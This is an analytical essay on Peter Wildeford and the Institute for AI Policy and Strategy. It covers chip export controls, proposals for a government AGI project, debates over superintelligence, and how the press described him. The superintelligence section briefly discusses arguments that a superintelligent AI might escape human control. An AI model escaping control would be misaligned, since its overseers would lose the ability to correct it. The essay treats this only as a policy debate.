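Wildeford's warning about loosening export controls has not come true so far. The US eased the rules on the H20 and the H200, yet its advantage in chips appears to have grown. That may only be because the Chinese government turned down the H200, so it is weak evidence of what large sales would do. Wildeford was right that Huawei had not caught up, but readers who took his headline to mean that the controls would keep Chinese models far behind would have been wrong within a year.

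### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Many people who think the United States is racing China to develop AI conclude that the US government should take charge. In November 2024 the commission that later heard Lohn's testimony recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted that the national security state would take over AI research whether or not people wanted it to.

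Wildeford wrote a post against such a project. He cited an estimate that one had a 34% chance of happening and warned that treating it as inevitable was dangerous. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, describes a forecasting workshop that produced the same figure. It is the average estimate of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, not Wildeford's own forecast.

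The forecast also covers something narrower than "a Manhattan Project". Participants estimated the chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. According to the full report, a project counted only if the government both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model for its own purposes. A large government project wouldn't count if a private company built such a system first, and neither would a private project that the government only funded.

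The estimate also assumes that somebody in the United States builds such a system first, by 2035. If the chance of that were 70%, the overall chance of a successful government-led project would be 0.7 × 34%, or about 24%. The forecasters averaged 28%, so the policy experts must have averaged about 41%.

Even at 41%, the project is far from inevitable, but believing that it is inevitable could help bring it about. If officials in Beijing think an American project is certain, they have a reason to start their own, which Washington could then use to justify starting one. Companies and researchers who expect a takeover may also stop arguing about whether it's a good idea. Wildeford's warning is reasonable for these reasons, though he may have had others in mind.

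Other writers have criticised the idea for different reasons. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that a single project would be bad because it would concentrate too much power. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want American leadership in AGI but prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it involved all of society. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, goes further and questions whether there is a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage. This objection also counts against combining a race with the "maximum denial" of chips to China, so Wildeford can't accept all of it.

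### Superintelligence, and whether AI is "normal"

Wildeford reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on 18 September 2025. The book claims that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding of AI, every person on Earth will die. A review in Lawfare gives some reasons for thinking that superintelligence is possible: companies could automate AI research and so speed it up greatly, and no law of physics makes machine minds inferior to biological ones.

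Wildeford thought Yudkowsky and Soares were overconfident but shared much of their worry. He phrased his title as a question, "If We Build AI Superintelligence, Do We All Die?", and wrote in the subtitle in *The Power Law* that anyone who wasn't "at least a little doomy" wasn't paying attention. These views are consistent because someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% would think Yudkowsky and Soares far too confident and still consider superintelligence one of the most dangerous projects in history.

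As a forecaster, Wildeford could be expected to criticize overconfidence. To justify "everyone dies", Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that superintelligence would escape human control every time, whoever built it and whatever precautions they took. Showing that it might escape is enough to support much stricter safety policy.

Earlier that month he had argued with people who find this way of thinking misguided. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that appeared in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. They count important technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal too.

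Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate three steps in their argument about timing, as a review in Jotwell explains. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. They think most recent progress has been invention, and that diffusion will take much longer. On 9 September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and Wildeford wrote the same day that AI is not a normal technology.

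Wildeford agrees with part of their case. In his own 2030 forecast, he allowed extra time for messy work that is harder to learn than programming, and he discussed delays in adoption on the Future of Life Institute Podcast in April 2026, after leaving IAPS. He disagrees with them mainly over whether slow adoption keeps people safe.

Slow adoption may delay AI's effect on jobs, at least for some years. Narayanan and Kapoor published a paper in February 2026 on the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably, and employers have good reason to wait until that gap closes. But a hacker doesn't have to wait for other organizations to adopt AI, and can keep trying an unreliable tool until it works. The podcast also covered the security implications of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Axios reported that by June the US government had put export controls on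 Anthropic's newest models. The risk of misuse can therefore rise as soon as a capability exists, and Wildeford's position is stronger on this point. Whether AI will escape human control is a separate question.

### Does a US lead make a pause more likely?

Wildeford's comment about leverage explains why China might agree to a pause, but the US would have to agree too. alesziegler argued that the more successful the controls are, the more the US would give up in an equal deal, and suggested that this might be why the superpowers agreed to nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

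As a hypothetical example, suppose the US and China each value winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and an equal pause at 60. If the US has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 80 to the US and 20 to China, so China accepts the pause and the US refuses. Both accept only if the US chance of winning is between 40% and 60%. A bigger US lead makes China more willing to pause, as Wildeford says, but above 60% a deal is impossible because the US would refuse.

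The result changes if both governments believe there is a 30% chance that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, which they also value at 0. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 80, or 56, to the US, so it prefers the pause. Both sides accept a pause if the US chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe, is between about 14% and 86%. Favouring a US lead is therefore compatible with wanting a pause, but only if the leading country fears catastrophe enough to stop. Wildeford's warnings about superintelligence may do as much to bring about a pause as the chip controls.

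Another supporter of controls in the same forum discussion doubted that they make a pause much more or less likely, and thought they mainly help if there is no deal, because a secure lead would give American companies time to spend on safety. This argument is simpler than Wildeford's and doesn't depend on Beijing's reaction, but it does require the companies to use the time for safety instead of extending their lead, or a government willing to make them. Wildeford's critic would first offer China an international framework and impose controls explicitly as the penalty for refusing it, much as governments tied sanctions on Russia to its aggression against Ukraine. The United States imposed the controls first, and has never told China what kind of AI agreement would end them.

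## What press coverage and readers' reactions show about IAPS

By the end of 2025 Wildeford was probably the best-known person at IAPS, and he wrote about many of the subjects the institute studied. His commentary could have lent IAPS some of his credibility as a forecaster, and it could also have tied the institute more closely to the effective altruism movement or made it look tougher on China. Press stories and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum are a poor measure of these effects, because they record how journalists or hosts described him, not what a congressional aide later thought of IAPS. A proper test would ask people such as congressional aides about the institute and compare the answers of those who follow Wildeford with the answers of those who don't.

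### How hosts and journalists identified him

Wildeford's largest audience probably came from The Daily Show, an American satirical news programme, where the comedian Ronny Chieng interviewed him about the risks of AI. MartinBerlin (2025) shared the segment on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 December in *Peter Wildeford featured on the Daily Show about the risks from AI*. Readers there liked it, and one said he had mentioned many real dangers and been funny "without making it all look ridiculous". Another wrote "Move aside, shrimp!", apparently because the show had earlier covered farmed shrimp welfare, another cause popular with effective altruists.

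When a reader asked how much of the conversation was scripted, Wildeford replied that Chieng had a bit of a script and improvised a lot. Wildeford had no script and didn't know what was in Chieng's, but they did many takes, so he could adapt. An edited comedy interview whose guest hadn't seen the script is weak evidence of what IAPS thinks. Neither the post nor the comments mention the institute, though IAPS included the segment among the highlights in its review of 2025.

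IAPS had also used Wildeford's press comments as publicity that spring, when TechCrunch quoted him on Google's safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Gülen (2025), retelling the story on 18 April, explained that Google had published the report weeks after launching the model and that experts found that it lacked key safety details. In *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, IAPS promoted the quotes as a sign of growing concern about how companies disclose risks.

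According to his MATS profile, Wildeford has also spoken about AI on Good Morning America and in TIME, Politico, The Information and Transformer. The profile gives no dates and lists him under his later job, so readers can't tell from it whether those outlets presented him as an IAPS executive, a forecaster or an advocate.

| Date | Appearance | How it identified him |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2025 | Gülen on Google's safety report | Co-founder of IAPS |
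| 2025 | Podcast interview on forecasting | Chief Advisory Executive and co-founder of IAPS |
| 5 December 2025 | MartinBerlin on the Daily Show segment | By name only |
| 17 December 2025 | AI:AM, live review of the year | "Author, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy" |
| Early 2026 | Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten | "a leader at EA organizations", naming Rethink Priorities and IAPS |
| 29 April 2026 | Future of Life Institute Podcast | Head of policy at the AI Policy Network |

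Some of these labels are imprecise. "Author" doesn't match any post Wildeford is known to have held at IAPS, and Marcus Davis was already the sole chief executive of Rethink Priorities when Alexander called Wildeford a leader there.

### Coverage of IAPS without Wildeford

Much of the attention IAPS received had little to do with Wildeford. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird examined how smugglers might get chips into the country, how many they might move and what could stop them. IAPS published the report on 4 October 2023, when Aird was the institute's acting co-director. Grunewald kept working on the subject, and journalists asked him for numbers.

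The Economist used Grunewald's work in the spring of 2025 in *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, a story that an Australian site republished under the name Beven. Grunewald estimated that smuggled American chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models in 2024. He also noted that the US bureau enforcing the controls had one export-control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia. The story names IAPS as his employer and doesn't mention Wildeford.

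In June, Grunewald and Tim Fist released a working paper with a probabilistic model of the trade. They estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS is a much better-known Washington think tank, so its name probably helped the paper at least as much as any association with Wildeford did.

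IAPS counted more than 40 media features on its research in 2025, in outlets including The Economist, The New York Times and TIME. It says they covered export controls, international governance and AI agents. IAPS does not break down the count, and some of the features may well quote Wildeford. The review lists his Daily Show segment separately, which suggests that IAPS saw the appearance as separate from coverage of its research.

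### Did his forecasting record help?

The best evidence that it did is the 2025 podcast interview. The host began by mentioning Wildeford's good record on Metaculus and his seat on its board. Wildeford then advised listeners to pay attention to forecasters like himself instead of television pundits with no record of being right, though he admitted that this was "a bit grandiose".

Later the host turned to the proposals IAPS had sent the White House and called them "your response". One was for a council that could quickly bring experts together to assess a sudden AI threat. Wildeford compared the council to a fire brigade, and added that governments also try to work out beforehand what might start a fire, which takes forecasting. Someone impressed by the first part of the interview had a reason to take the institute's proposal more seriously. IAPS could have gained credibility this way, though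 the interview can't show whether anyone changed their mind about it.

Alexander recommended Wildeford more warmly but more narrowly, calling him "a forecasting celebrity" and writing that the contest results suggested readers should rely on his blogging about geopolitics. This is an endorsement of *The Power Law*, which isn't an IAPS publication. Wildeford had at most a few months left at the institute by then, so the contest win had little time to help IAPS while he worked there.

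Wildeford's earlier high placings in forecasting contests had more time to influence press coverage, but IAPS gave them little attention in its publicity. Neither its item on the TechCrunch story nor its review of 2025 mentions that he is a forecaster. Journalists also had a simpler reason to cite the institute, since it could give them figures for a trade that smugglers try to hide. Wildeford's scores on election questions don't show whether Grunewald's figures are right.

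### The link to effective altruism

Alexander's phrase "EA organizations" links both Wildeford and IAPS to effective altruism. Wildeford is open about his own connection and has described himself on the forum as an effective altruist of more than 14 years.

But a journalist had applied the label to IAPS within weeks of its first publications. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported for the news site Semafor on 20 October that the institute had started publishing research in late September. She traced its money to Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the previous year to study AI governance. Open Philanthropy's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. An unnamed source also told her that IAPS was coordinating with CNAS, which Open Philanthropy had also funded. Wildeford's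 name doesn't appear in the article.

Matsakis also criticised IAPS by name, placing it in "the same broad ideological tradition" as Daniel Colson's AI Policy Institute because both worried mainly about AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on the planet. She wrote that there were plenty of good arguments against making this the primary focus of AI policy, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside "this bubble". IAPS did not respond to her request for comment.

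Her account of the funding is sound, and Open Philanthropy has since supported IAPS directly, including with a grant it revised to $3,011,895 in July 2024. Her criticism is less well supported, because she didn't set out the good arguments she had in mind or identify an IAPS recommendation that the funding had distorted. Still, the institute's usual description of itself doesn't rebut her criticism. IAPS refuses corporate money, which protects it from one kind of pressure, and calls itself nonpartisan, which concerns political parties, but it could do both and still share its funder's outlook. The stronger defence is that people who don't share that outlook find the research useful, as The Economist apparently did.

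Wildeford is hard to separate entirely from this link, because he was jointly running Rethink Priorities when it set up IAPS. But Matsakis could have written the same article even if he had never started a newsletter or appeared on television. Wildeford's later publicity probably reinforced the association among people who already knew the movement, like the forum readers who congratulated him.

Those readers would also have taken the label as a compliment. It was more awkward in Washington in 2023, because prosecutors had charged Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest backers, with fraud. Matsakis noted that Colson, once an active leader in the movement, had been trying to distance himself from it.

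### A firm line on China

Readers of Wildeford's posts on Huawei who learned where he worked might assume that IAPS was hawkish too. The institute's own documents could give the same impression. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*, which it sent to the White House science office in March 2025, concentrates on ways to "build trust in American AI, deny advantages to adversaries, and prepare to adapt". The podcast host introduced IAPS in similar terms, as a think tank "focused on enhancing national competitiveness in AI", though that wording may have come from the institute.

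Wildeford didn't always mention IAPS in his arguments. In his clearest defence of chip controls on the Effective Altruism Forum, he introduced himself only as "someone working on export control policy", so readers who didn't already know about IAPS had no reason to connect it with his argument.

In the same submission, IAPS called itself a nonpartisan research non-profit. Supporting chip controls did not contradict that in March 2025, since President Biden had imposed the controls and the Trump administration extended them to Nvidia's H20 a few weeks later. After Trump allowed H200 sales in December, anyone arguing for strict controls was opposing the policy of a sitting Republican president, and could look partisan even if their views had not changed.

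The institute's work on China covers more than competition. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* lists research on international coordination and on what US-China competition means for global stability. In 2025, IAPS researchers studied China's AI Safety and Development Association and how it deals with pressures at home and abroad.

The Economist story suggests that journalists can use the institute's research without adopting its policies. It drew on Grunewald for evidence that the controls leaked, but concluded that America should innovate faster "rather than clamp down harder". IAPS took the same leaks as a reason to strengthen the controls. If the institute does have a reputation for toughness on China, it more likely comes from Grunewald's smuggling research and the institute's own submissions than from Wildeford's newsletter.

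### The appeal for Alex Bores

Readers could easily attribute Wildeford's personal views to IAPS, as with his support in 2026 for Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Wildeford wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a win for Bores would be very valuable for AI safety and animal welfare. He praised Bores for championing the RAISE Act, a New York bill on AI safety, and mentioned that Bores was a vegetarian. He also asked readers to contact friends in the district and linked to LinkedIn and Facebook searches for finding them.

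Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by technology executives and investors, had raised more than $100 million to support fast AI development and lighter regulation. Bores was its top target. He lost the race to another Democrat, Micah Lasher, on 23 June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Wildeford wrote that the election was "very close". If he meant that it was soon, he was almost certainly at the AI Policy Network by then, since he held a post there by 29 April. If he meant that the race was tight, the appeal could be somewhat older. The later date is more likely, because he was asking people to message voters.

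The difference matters because US law bars charities like Rethink Priorities, the institute's sponsor, from supporting or opposing candidates, even in a primary between members of the same party. Charity staff may still campaign as private citizens. Wildeford said he could personally vouch for Bores and didn't claim to speak for an employer. His appeal therefore wouldn't have been an IAPS endorsement even if he had still worked there, but it would have given critics an easy reason to question whether IAPS was "nonpartisan".

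AI:AM also lists both Bores and Wildeford as guests on its programme of 17 December 2025, before Wildeford changed jobs, and bills Wildeford under IAPS. A reader who saw that listing and the forum appeal without checking the dates could easily conclude that an IAPS executive had campaigned for Bores.
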